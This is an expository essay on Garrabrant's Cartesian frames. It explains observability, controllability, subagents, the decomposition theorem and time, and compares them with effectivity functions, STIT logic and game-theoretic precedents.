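The matrix contains no sensor, so Garrabrant defines observation by what it makes possible. An agent who can observe whether it is raining can do one thing if it rains and another if it doesn't. Formally, S is observable if for any two options a₀ and a₁ the agent has an option a such that, for every e in E,

- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

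Let S be rain, {ur, nr}. The agent with two options can't observe S, because "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would need a row with the entries ur and ns, which the matrix lacks. Its only observable sets are the empty set and W, which are trivially observable because one of the two conditions never applies. The agent with four options has a row for every combination of an entry under rain and an entry under sun, so it can observe both rain and sun.

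If S is observable, then so is its complement, since you can swap a₀ and a₁. If S and T are both observable, then so is their union. Because S is observable, some option a₂ copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. Because T is observable, another option copies a₀ inside T and a₂ outside it. This option copies a₀ in the union and a₁ everywhere else. An agent therefore observes whatever follows logically from its observations, and the theory does not distinguish raw sense data from conclusions drawn from them.

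The definition of observability is all or nothing, although Garrabrant hopes to allow for approximation. Removing a single row can make an event unobservable. If the agent who sees the weather loses the row for the perverse option of carrying an umbrella only in the sun, three options remain: always carrying it, never carrying it, and carrying it only in the rain. This agent can clearly still respond to rain, but rain is no longer observable, because the definition requires the missing row.

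### The meteor

Now add the meteor column, with m for the world in which the agent is never born:

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns | m |
| **Umbrella only if the sun shines** | nr | us | m |

Adding the remote possibility of a meteor leaves the agent's options unchanged, but the agent now controls nothing, because it can't prevent any set that contains m or ensure any set that doesn't. It can still ensure nine sets, as many as before, including {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella".

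To avoid this result, Garrabrant considers using ensurable sets as the agent's outputs. He keeps controllable sets because they have other convenient properties, and because one can delete the meteor column and ask what the agent controls assuming no meteor strikes. This is a reasonable repair, but nearly every agent has some environment in which it never gets to act, so for most realistic agents somebody will have to choose which columns to delete.

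Oddly, the agent can observe whether the meteor strikes, even though no agent would be left to observe anything if it did. All rows have the same entry in the meteor column, so any option the agent chooses matches every other option there. The observable sets are the eight unions of {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m}, counting the empty union.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

In the examples so far, no set is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant proved that this holds in every frame with at least one environment. The proof uses the lemma that if S is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S.

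Suppose some column e breaks this rule. Then some option a₀ has a₀ · e outside S, and some option a₁ has a₁ · e inside S. Because S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ in worlds inside S and a₁ in worlds outside it. If the world a · e is inside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column breaks the rule.

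If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column has entries both inside and outside S. By the lemma, S can't be observable, which proves the theorem for frames with at least one column. If an agent has options but no possible environments, every set is ensurable, preventable and observable, because there is no environment in which a counterexample could occur.

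The contradiction has the form of the liar paradox. In the smallest case, a single column has two entries, w₀ and w₁. To observe w₁, the agent would need a plan that produces w₀ if the world turns out to be w₁, and w₁ if it turns out to be w₀. No additional row could carry out this plan. By contrast, the agent who can't see the rain merely lacks rows that it might have had. The lemma's condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient. This agent's matrix meets the condition, because each column lies wholly inside or outside {ur, nr}, but rain is still not observable.

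A stronger result follows in one more step. Suppose only that S is observable and ensurable. The row that ensures S puts an entry of every column inside S, so by the lemma every column lies entirely inside S. An agent can therefore ensure a fact it can observe only if that fact is inevitable, meaning that it holds in every cell of the matrix.

These proofs follow quickly from the definition. Its condition refers to the world that results from the agent's own plan, not to a signal that arrives beforehand. The definition does not involve time, yet the theorem separates facts the agent can respond to from facts it can settle. Garrabrant took this as a first hint that an order in time might be recoverable from the matrix.

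### The bystander who observes everything

Consider two extreme frames over the same four worlds. In one, a bystander has a single option, and the four columns determine everything:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bystander** | ur | nr | us | ns |

The other frame is its transpose, with four rows and one column, so the agent picks the world outright. The counts for all five frames are:

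| Agent | Ensurable sets | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can't see the weather** | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **Sees the weather** | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| **Sees the weather, meteor possible** | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| **Bystander** | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| **Picks the world** | 15 | 14 | 2 |

The bystander observes all 16 sets, and the agent who picks the world observes only the two trivial ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect. The bystander has only one option, a, so its only conditional plan is "if S, do a, otherwise do a", which is just a. The agent who picks the world has options that would falsify any nontrivial fact it was conditioning on.

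Garrabrant answers that in a theory of choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. This is consistent, but it makes "observe" misleading. The definition doesn't distinguish an agent who knows whether it is raining from one whose choices make no difference. An agent can also lose observations by gaining options. If taking an umbrella is the agent's only option, rain is observable, but it becomes unobservable if the agent can also leave the umbrella at home.

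Control theory uses the same two words differently. nLab's *controllability and observability* explains that they refer to the capacities to control a system's state and to detect it from observations, and that the two are dual. Only half of such a duality holds for Cartesian frames. If a set is observable and could turn out either way, some columns lie inside it and others outside, so it becomes controllable when you transpose the matrix. The converse fails, because transposing the first umbrella table gives a frame whose agent controls the rain, but the original agent doesn't observe it.

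### Strength, and a handshake

Garrabrant reads morphisms as comparisons of strength, under which some agents are not comparable. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a student before a test. She was stronger yesterday, when she could still have decided to copy someone's answers, and she would be stronger today if she knew what kind of teacher was marking the test. But there is no morphism in either direction between the student who could cheat and the student who knows about the teacher.

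The fourth post of the sequence, *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, restates control in terms of morphisms. Let 1_S be the frame with a single row that lists the worlds in S, one per column. A morphism from 1_S to C sends that row to some row a of C and sends each column e of C to a world in S, which has to equal a · e. Such a morphism therefore exists exactly when some row a ensures S. Similarly, S is controllable exactly when there is a morphism to C from the sum of 1_S and the corresponding frame for the worlds outside S. Since morphisms compose, a stronger agent can ensure and control every set that the weaker one can.

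The set S is observable in C when C is equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds inside S and the other with all its worlds outside. For example, the product of the rain and sun frames gave the agent who sees the weather. Equivalent frames have the same observable sets, but, unlike with control, a morphism from one frame to another doesn't guarantee any relation between their observable sets.

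Garrabrant's handshake example shows how far the two notions can diverge. World w₁ is a handshake and w₀ is anything else:

| | Other keeps hand down | Other offers hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep hand down** | w₀ | w₀ |
| **Offer hand** | w₀ | w₁ |

Morphisms run both ways between this table and a frame with a single cell, w₀, as they did between the lateness table and its single cell, because the larger table shrinks to w₀ if either the agent commits to keeping its hand down or the other person promises to. The agents in the two frames can therefore ensure exactly the same sets, those containing w₀, and neither controls anything. However, only the agent in the single-cell frame can "observe" whether a handshake happens, even though a handshake is possible only in the larger table.

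Controllable sets are also harder to compute than ensurable ones. In the sum of two frames the agent picks which game to play, so, apart from a degenerate case, it can ensure whatever it could ensure in either game. Garrabrant originally claimed the same for control, and a reader found a counterexample with worlds x and y:

| First game | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | y | x |
| **Option 2** | x | x |

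| Second game | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | x | y |
| **Option 2** | y | y |

In the first game the agent can guarantee x but not y, and in the second it can guarantee y but not x, so it doesn't control {x} in either game. An agent who can choose which game to play does control {x}. Garrabrant deleted the claim and explained that early versions of the theory had only ensurable sets.

### Deciding whether a morphism exists

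Garrabrant's conjecture about NP-completeness is true for finite frames written out as matrices, and the proof is short. Nobody addressed the conjecture in the comments on the post.

A proposed morphism can be checked quickly, by comparing one pair of entries for each combination of a row of the first frame and a column of the second. It remains to show that finding a morphism is as hard as some problem already known to be NP-complete, and three-colouring is a convenient choice. This is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph, some of which are joined by edges, can each be coloured red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour.

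We can build two frames, C and D, from the graph. In C, each row is a point, and each column is an edge with a different colour assigned to each end. In D, each row is a point with a colour, and each column is an edge. In both frames, each entry records the point and the edge, plus the point's colour if the point is an end of the edge.

A morphism from C to D sends points forward to coloured points and edges backward to coloured edges. Matching entries must name the same point and the same edge, so the forward function can only assign a colour to each point, and the backward function can only assign two colours to each edge, one for each end. Where a point is an end of an edge, the entries must also agree on the point's colour. Every column of C has different colours at its two ends, so the colouring of the points is valid. Conversely, any valid colouring gives a morphism.

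For a triangle, C is a 3-by-18 matrix, D is 9 by 3, and there are six morphisms, one for each way to colour the triangle. For four points all joined to one another, the matrices are 4 by 36 and 12 by 6, and there is no morphism because three colours aren't enough. An efficient general test for whether a morphism exists would therefore give an efficient test for three-colouring, and so for every problem in NP. The number of worlds in this construction grows with the graph, so the argument doesn't cover frames over a small fixed set of worlds.

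### Ensurability in game theory

Game theorists had defined ensurable sets decades earlier. In Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, the term is α-effectivity, which the paper credits to work from 1982 onward, beginning with Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg. A coalition is α-effective for a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that leads into the set whatever the other players do. Write K for the coalition, σ for strategies and o for the function from strategies to outcomes:

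| | Condition |
|---|---|
| **α-effectivity** | X ∈ E(K) if and only if ∃σ_K ∀σ_{N∖K} : o(σ_K, σ_{N∖K}) ∈ X |
| **Ensurability** | S ∈ Ensure(C) if and only if ∃a ∀e : a · e ∈ S |

If the coalition is the agent and everyone else is the environment, these are the same condition. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) discusses two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. If they dress at the same time, each can guarantee only facts about their own shirt. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, the second has four strategies and can guarantee that the shirts match. The second person's matrix is then the table for the agent who sees the weather, with the first person's shirt in place of the weather and the second person's shirt in place of the umbrella.

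Peleg was analysing legal rights. The sequential procedure misrepresents the right to choose one's own shirt because it gives the second person a power that this right doesn't include. Peleg starts with a person who sees something and derives the extra power. Garrabrant reasons in the opposite direction, from the list of options to what the agent must be able to see.

Vannucci also defines β-effectivity, which swaps the quantifiers in α-effectivity. A coalition is β-effective for a set if, for every choice by the others, it has some reply that leads into the set. The agent who can't see the weather is β-effective for matching it but not α-effective, because the right reply exists in each case but the agent doesn't know which case it is in. Letting the agent see the weather makes all of its β-effective sets ensurable.

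Coalition logic expresses these powers in a formal language. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly 1999) introduced an operator for "this coalition is α-effective for φ", written [K]φ in later work. In Garrabrant's terms, coalition K controls φ when [K]φ and [K]¬φ both hold, so control needs no separate symbol. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini) illustrates the logic with a model in which the coalition of all players can achieve p and can also achieve ¬p, and therefore controls p.

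The older literature also has results that the posts on Cartesian frames don't. One is Pauly's theorem, which gives five conditions that are sufficient for a list of powers to come from a matrix. One of the conditions is that disjoint coalitions can combine their powers. Goranko and colleagues found that the theorem fails for some games with infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one player, who is effective for every infinite set of natural numbers and for no finite one. In a real one-player game, each strategy leads to a single number, so the player would be effective for the set containing only that number. They repaired the theorem by adding a condition, but the original version holds for finite games.

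*Cartesian Frames*, the 2021 paper that gives the philosophers' version of the framework, quotes another precursor, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true.

### Observability is not a matter of effectivity

If ensurable sets are old, one might suspect that observable sets are just a way of repackaging them. They aren't, and a small example proves it. Suppose that on rainy days the agent decides about an umbrella, and on sunny days it decides whether to go to the park, where there will be a picnic only if a friend is free:

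| | Rain | Sun, friend busy | Sun, friend free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella; stay in** | umbrella | no picnic | no picnic |
| **Umbrella; park** | umbrella | no picnic | picnic |
| **No umbrella; stay in** | wet | no picnic | no picnic |
| **No umbrella; park** | wet | no picnic | picnic |

Rain, the set {umbrella, wet}, is observable here. Deleting the last row makes it unobservable, because no remaining row combines going without an umbrella in the rain with going to the park in the sun. But the agent can still ensure exactly what it could before. The deleted row guaranteed only {wet, no picnic, picnic}, and the row above it guarantees the smaller set {wet, no picnic}. The columns still contain the same worlds, so the environment's powers haven't changed either, and agent and environment together can still reach the same four worlds. The two frames have the same effectivity function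 but different observable sets, so determining what is observable in Garrabrant's sense requires the matrix, not just the effectivity function.

### Seeing to it that

Philosophers study agency with a family of logics called STIT, short for "seeing to it that", which Goranko and colleagues list alongside coalition logic. The deliberative STIT operator is the closest to control. An agent deliberatively sees to it that φ if its choice guarantees φ and φ was not already settled. Because of the second condition, no agent deliberatively sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

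In a matrix, the agent can deliberatively see to S if some row lies wholly inside S and at least one entry lies outside S. Control is stricter because it requires a whole row outside S. The agent who can't see the weather can deliberatively see to six sets, all the ensurable ones except W, and controls two of them. With the meteor in the table, the agent can deliberatively see to eight sets and controls none. It can see to it that it carries an umbrella unless a meteor strikes, which is a sensible description of what people do when they take an umbrella. In this example, the philosophers' condition seems a better account of agency than control.

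In STIT terms, an agent in a frame with at least one environment controls S exactly when it can deliberatively see to S and can also deliberatively see to the complement of S. Garrabrant's stronger theorem becomes the statement that an agent can never deliberatively see to anything it can observe. The STIT operator describes what an agent does, while a Cartesian frame contains only options, so one has to add "it is possible that" to the operator to get a statement about options.

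### A precedent for observability

The closest relative of observability comes from attempts to recover a game's tree from its table. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993) identified a property of information sets, which are groups of positions in the tree that the player to move can't tell apart. The property, which they call strategic independence, requires roughly that for any two of the player's strategies that allow play to reach the information set, there is a third that copies the first if the opponents' strategies also allow play to reach it, and the second otherwise. Strategic independence still holds in the reduced normal form, the table left after merging strategies with identical consequences, so one can define counterparts of information sets from the table alone.

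This is very close to Garrabrant's condition, and it appeared 27 years earlier. Swinkels and colleagues and Garrabrant all aimed to recover the tree. Swinkels and colleagues wanted information sets in the table so that they could apply solution concepts (rules for predicting how rational players will act) there, while Garrabrant wanted to define input for an agent without a fixed boundary.

The definitions differ in what the plan is conditional on. For Swinkels and colleagues, it is the opponents' strategies, which are columns of the table. For Garrabrant, it is a set of worlds, and whether the outcome falls in that set could in principle depend on what the agent does. The lemma about columns shows that this never happens for an observable set, so every observable set amounts to a set of columns. The lemma therefore connects the two definitions and lets Garrabrant compare observation with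 control, since both are now properties of the same kind of set. The idea that seeing something means having every plan conditional on it predates 2020. Garrabrant goes beyond the earlier condition by stating the idea for arbitrary facts about the world and proving that an agent cannot control a fact it can observe.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that the reduced normal form alone may not be enough to reconstruct a game's tree. Garrabrant's merging of duplicate rows discards labels in the same way, so a Cartesian frame can at best give some features of the tree, such as what an agent could condition on.

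## Subagents, levels of description and time in Cartesian frames

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild offer philosophers a way to relate descriptions of the same acts at different levels of detail, and to relate an agent's acts to those of a larger agent that contains it. They call their treatment of agents within agents a novel contribution. Both methods use the same construction, which takes the outcomes of one table to pick rows in another.

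### From detailed worlds to coarse ones

Suppose one set of worlds, V, records only whether Amy had a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, while another, W, also records the colour of her socks. A function p from W to V sends each detailed world to the coarse world it belongs to. Applying p to every entry of a frame C over W, while keeping the same rows and columns, gives a frame over V, denoted p°(C) in the paper.

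In the paper's example, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and may find that there is none:

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges, chocolate | Apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **Don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. Let p replace each snack with its level. The two columns without chocolate become identical, and so do the two with it, so the table collapses:

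| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **Don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has dropped out because it makes no difference to the decision.

Morphisms remain morphisms after this change, because applying p to both sides of a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f gives the same equation between coarse worlds. So p° is a functor, a map between categories that respects composition. This result follows in one line from the definition of a Chu space and involves no idea of agency. The paper adds a use for it in decision theory, where Leonard Savage asked what guarantee we have that the best act in a simplified "small world" would still be best in a more detailed one. The functor relates the two tables but doesn't provide that guarantee.

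Going from coarse to detailed is harder, because level 2 could mean an apple or an orange. The paper lets the environment decide. Take a frame R whose rows are the coarse worlds and whose entries are detailed ones:

| | Apple day | Orange day |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | apple | orange |
| **3** | chocolate | chocolate |

We now replace each entry of the small snack table with the matching row of R. In general, R° sends a frame (B, F, ⋆) over V to (B, F × E, ⋄), where E is the set of columns of R and b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e. Here the two columns become the four columns of the original table. This process does not always recover the original table. For example, if apples never came with chocolate, the original table would have three columns, but going down to levels and back up would still produce four.

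### Observable at one level but not at another

If an agent can ensure a detailed fact, it can also ensure the coarse version. Observability is less simple. Garrabrant's example is an AI that has to say whether a number is prime and that heats up if it works out the answer. Four options are enough to show the effect (each world also records whether the number was prime):

| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
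| **Say "prime"** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **Say "not prime"** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **Work it out, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **Work it out, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option that copies the first row for primes and the second row for other numbers. That option would be right and cool in both columns, but no such option exists. If we delete the temperature from the worlds, the four rows contain every combination of right and wrong, so the AI can observe primality.

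A fact that is observable in the detailed description stays observable in any coarser one that still records it, because a row that copies two others entry by entry still copies them after p is applied.

The result makes sense if observing means being able to carry out conditional plans, because a conditional plan has to be indistinguishable from the plan it copies. But real agents use energy and change their internal state when they process information. If the worlds include these details, most real agents will observe almost nothing, so anyone applying the definition has to choose a level of description that leaves out the agent's own workings.

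### One agent inside another

Garrabrant uses "subagent" for two relations that seem different. A football player is a subagent of the team, and an agent who has made a commitment is a subagent of the same agent before making it. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, he makes the philosophical claim that these are primarily one concept and offers the simplicity of the definition as partial support.

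More intuitively, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcomes are choices of D's agent. Formally, there is a frame Z, whose entries are options of D's agent, such that C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z). The same construction refined the snack table, with D's options in place of the coarse worlds.

The vote by Jack, Kate and Luke shows how it works. Let D be the team of Jack and Kate, with four rows for their pairs of votes and two columns for Luke's vote. Let Z be:

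| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | both for | only Jack for |
| **Jack against** | only Kate for | neither for |

Each entry of Z is a row of the team's table. Replacing the entries with those rows gives Jack's own frame, a table with two rows for Jack and four columns for the votes of Kate and Luke. The paper calls this the currying definition, after currying, which turns a function of two arguments into a function that takes one argument and returns another function.

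The categorical definition of a subagent uses only morphisms. Let ⊥ be the frame with a single column that lists every world, so that its agent picks the world. A morphism from C to ⊥ sends that column back to some column e of C, and the equation for morphisms then forces each row a to go to the world a · e, so there is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each column of C. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be split into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

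In terms of columns, this requires that for each column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists this as the covering definition. Different columns may need different morphisms. For example, there are two morphisms from Jack's frame to the team's, one for each way Kate might vote. Each covers the two columns of Jack's frame in which Kate votes that way, so together they cover all four.

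The definitions agree because Z can be built from the morphisms from C to D. Suppose the covering definition holds. Let the rows of Z be the rows of C, let its columns be all the morphisms (g, h) from C to D, and let the entry in row a and column (g, h) be g(a). Then D°(Z) has a column for each pair of a morphism (g, h) and a column f of D, and its entry in row a is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f). So every column of D°(Z) is a copy of a column of C, and by assumption every column of C appears, which means the two frames differ only in duplicate columns. Conversely, given Z, each column y of Z gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D that sends a row x to the option in row x and column y of Z, and sends each column f of D back to the column (y, f). Together these morphisms cover every column of D°(Z).

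The subagent relation takes ⊥ and the idea of splitting a morphism from Chu theory, but it is not the relation a category theorist would have chosen. A commenter with experience in category theory pointed out on the post that the usual notion of a part, a subobject, is stricter. It requires a single morphism that is one-to-one on rows and reaches every column. The driver with two roads is a subobject of the driver with three, but Jack is not a subobject of his team, because a single morphism can reach only two of his four columns. To count Jack as a part, Garrabrant needed a new definition that lets the morphism vary with the column.

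The new relation is reflexive and transitive, but two different agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose that Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Cake** | cake | cake |
| **Pie** | pie | pie |
| **Let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob choose between cake and pie, so the team's table has two rows and one column. Alice is a subagent of the team. But if she commits to not asking Bob, her last row disappears and the two columns become identical. This leaves the team's table, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. Letting Bob decide resembles a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses at random. Garrabrant conjectured that for finite frames, mutual subagents always differ by something like adding and removing mixed strategies. He knew that this fails for infinite frames, and he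 had no general description of when two frames are mutual subagents.

### Commitments, teams and the decomposition theorem

The paper then defines the two relations separately. C is an additive subagent of D if, up to duplicates, C is D with some rows deleted. For example, the driver who commits to not taking the country road can still take the seaside road or the highway, and she faces the same weather as before.

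C is a multiplicative subagent of D if D's options can be written as pairs (x, y), where C's agent chooses x and y becomes part of C's environment. The same function f(x, y, z) gives the entries of both tables. D has rows (x, y) and columns z, while C has rows x and columns (y, z). For Jack, x is his vote, y is Kate's and z is Luke's. A committed agent has fewer options, while a team member's options are less refined because each settles only part of what the team does.

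An additive subagent has a Z with only one column, so the subagent alone determines which of D's options results. A multiplicative subagent has a Z in which every option of D appears.

Teams have a symmetry that commitments lack. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C is a subagent of D and the environment of D is a subagent of the environment of C. For example, if Jack and Kate form a team whose environment is Luke, then Jack is part of the team, and Luke is part of Jack's environment, which consists of Kate and Luke.

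The decomposition theorem states that C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. Every subagent is thus a member of a team that has made a commitment. To prove this, suppose that C₀ is equivalent to C₁°(Z), and let C₂ be C₁ without the rows that don't appear in Z. C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁ because only rows were removed. Since none of the removed rows appear in Z, C₂°(Z) is the same frame as C₁°(Z). Every row of C₂ appears in Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive, so C₀ is a subagent of C₁.

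Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children who can play either baseball or football. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the original group, and Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the team. The intermediate frame is easy to interpret here, though he warns that it may seem less natural in other cases.

The theorem supports the claim that there is one concept here, but someone who began with commitment and team membership as separate ideas could define "subagent" as one followed by the other and lose nothing. The mathematics therefore doesn't show whether the single concept or the pair is more basic.

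A second theorem from the 2020 posts shows that there is a morphism from one frame to another exactly when you can get from the first to the second by deleting columns and then adding rows, up to duplicates. The two kinds of strength that Garrabrant read into morphisms, more options and less interference, therefore account for every morphism.

### Four operations for redrawing the boundary

The paper turns these relations into operations that produce new frames from old ones:

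| Operation | Change to the table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Committing** | Keep only some rows | An additive subagent |
| **Assuming** | Keep only some columns | The same options with fewer possible environments |
| **Externalizing** | Move a choice from the rows to the columns | A multiplicative subagent |
| **Internalizing** | Move a choice from the columns to the rows | A multiplicative superagent |

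Transposing the table turns committing into assuming and externalizing into internalizing. Deleting the meteor column from the umbrella table is a case of assuming.

Externalizing starts by dividing the options into groups. Each row of the new table is a rule q that picks one option from every group, each column is a pair (b, e) of a group and an old column, and the entry is q(b) · e. For the team of Jack and Kate, grouping the four options by Jack's vote gives two groups of two, so there are four rules. One of them is "Kate votes the same way as Jack".

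The agent that remains is therefore a Kate who can respond to Jack's vote, whereas Kate's original frame had only two rows. Both versions of Kate are multiplicative subagents of the team, but this operation produces the one who moves second. Similarly, the paper's explanation represents one player by a grouping of the team's options and the other by a function on the groups, so the second player always replies to the first. This is a limitation when taking apart a team whose members act at the same time, but it is useful for describing time.

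Each operation can also be defined from facts about the world. Committing to a set S of worlds keeps the rows that lie wholly inside S, and assuming S keeps the columns that do. Garrabrant shows that both can be written with operations from linear logic. Assuming S gives the tensor of C with the one-row frame 1_S, which is the team formed by C's agent and a partner who has only one option and a guarantee that the world will be in S. Committing to S gives the lollipop 1_S ⊸ C. Given a partition of the worlds, externalizing puts two options in the same group if, in each environment, both lead to the same part of the partition. He gives no such formula for externalizing or internalizing, which he defines through the groups and rules.

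### Time

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* promised to derive a version of time from the pattern of entries. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of the sequence, attempts this with an example in which Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef then picks the third. He has eight options, because he can combine either first digit with any of four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy the second digit or reverse it. The columns are Zoe's four rules for responding to the first digit.

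In this table, Yosef can't observe the second digit, even though he sees it before he picks the third. An observable set must contain all of each column or none of it, but the column where Zoe copies the first digit has some worlds where the second digit is 0 and others where it is 1.

To express this, we externalize the first digit. Yosef's options fall into two groups of four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 rules that pick one from each. After merging duplicates, the columns are the four possible pairs of opening digits. The 16 rows are all the ways of making the third digit depend on the first two, and the second digit is now observable. Yosef has more rows than before, even though he no longer chooses the first digit, because he can now specify a third digit for each first digit. Garrabrant therefore defines a partition V as observable after time T if it is observable in the frame produced by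 externalizing T.

This definition can reveal an order even though nothing in the table is marked as earlier or later. If you externalize the third digit instead of the first, the second digit remains unobservable. If Yosef always makes the third digit 0 and Zoe copies the first digit, his choice of the first digit leads to 000 or 110, which differ in the second digit. So the table shows that Yosef sees the second digit in time for his choice of the third but not for his choice of the first.

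To model a whole history, Garrabrant uses a sequence of partitions, each splitting the parts of the one before. The first has a single part, and the last puts every world in its own part. Two worlds share a part at a given time if their histories agree up to then. Externalizing each partition gives a series of agents, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Each agent represents Yosef from a given time onward, not at a single moment, so he can "observe" the second digit as soon as he has fixed the first.

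Garrabrant proves that along any such series the agent never gains controllable sets and never loses observable ones. For Yosef, out of 256 sets of worlds, the counts are:

| | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 162 | 2 |
| **After the first digit** | 16 | 16 |
| **After the second digit** | 16 | 16 |
| **After the third digit** | 0 | 256 |

Nothing changes for Yosef while Zoe chooses. At the end he is the bystander who has one option and observes everything. This case, which looked like a defect in the definition, is the natural last stage of a process. Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to condition on it.

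However, the theorem holds for every nested sequence of partitions, including one that puts the third digit before the first, so falling control and rising observation are not evidence that a proposed order is correct. Somebody also has to supply the partitions. The definition of "observable after" can be used to test a proposed order, but the framework doesn't yet produce one from the table alone. Garrabrant writes that he has only touched the surface of the subject. He suggests, among other things, collecting all pairs of partitions U and V such that some subagent could choose U while observing V. There is a trade-off between how detailed U and V can be, which he thinks looks a lot like time.

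He also wondered whether gaining an observation by waiting and gaining one by coarsening the worlds might be the same thing. A reader argued against this, using the example of the AI that heats up. A coarse description that treats every outcome as hot changes which worlds appear in the table. Externalizing only rearranges the worlds already there, so no amount of it can have the same effect.

### Eight definitions of observability

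The operations also give new ways to define what an agent can observe. Garrabrant states eight definitions for a finite partition of the worlds into parts S₁, …, Sₙ, and proves them equivalent, apart from exceptions for agents with no options:

| Definition | The agent of C can observe the partition if |
|---|---|
| **Subsets** | each part is observable in the original sense |
| **Conditional policies** | for every way of assigning an option to each part, some option copies the assigned one in each part |
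| **Additive** | C is equivalent to a product C₁ & … & Cₙ, where the worlds of Cᵢ all lie in Sᵢ |
| **Assuming** | the same holds when Cᵢ is C with Sᵢ assumed |
| **Multiplicative** | C is equivalent to a tensor C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where the agent of Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ |
| **Constructive multiplicative** | the same holds when Cᵢ is the product of C with Sᵢ assumed and a one-row frame listing C's other worlds |
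| **Internalizing-externalizing** | C is equivalent to some frame that results from internalizing the partition and then externalizing it |
| **Constructive internalizing-externalizing** | internalizing and then externalizing the partition in C gives back C |

The agent who sees the weather before deciding about an umbrella satisfies all eight definitions. In the additive version, the agent's frame is the product of the rain and sun frames. In the multiplicative version, the agent is a team of two, one whose choice matters only in the rain and one whose choice matters only in the sun.

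The last definition tests whether an agent can observe the weather by giving it control of the weather and then taking that control away. While it has control, the agent can combine any weather with any decision about the umbrella, and after losing control it can still make the umbrella depend on the weather. If the agent could already see the weather, it ends with the same options it had at the start. An agent who couldn't see the weather starts with two options and ends with four, so the test correctly shows that it couldn't observe rain.

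Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative version. In the additive version, each part of the agent is guaranteed that only certain worlds are possible, as if an observation had deleted the others. In the multiplicative version, all the worlds remain, and each part is guaranteed that its choices make no difference in some of them. He calls this view "updateless", a term from decision theory for agents who choose a complete plan in advance and don't discard possibilities as they learn. The two views coincide when observation is perfect. He expects the updateless view to work better when observation is imperfect, since a part of an agent can have a very small effect where it is supposed to have none. This is a reason to choose the multiplicative definition, but it is not yet a result, because he has not worked out the approximate theory.

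Half of the list uses only the older operations or the original condition on plans, and "assuming" can be reduced to a tensor. The equivalences still show when a table splits both as a product and as a tensor along the same partition, a question that people working on Chu spaces had no reason to ask.

### Agents within agents in game theory

The idea that one agent can be part of another predates Cartesian frames. Effectivity functions already assign powers to every coalition, and a coalition's members are inside it in the sense that Jack is inside his team. Game theorists also divide single players. Reinhard Selten's agent normal form, introduced in 1975, assigns a separate agent to each of a player's information sets. The rain-decider and the sun-decider in the multiplicative definition closely resemble these agents.

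But these notions start from a given list of players or a given tree. Garrabrant's relation is defined directly between two tables, and the same definition covers a coalition member and an agent who has given up an option. It also allows mutual subagents, such as Alice and her team, whereas two different coalitions can't each contain the other. The new contributions are therefore a single definition, stated in terms of morphisms, and the theorem that decomposes it.

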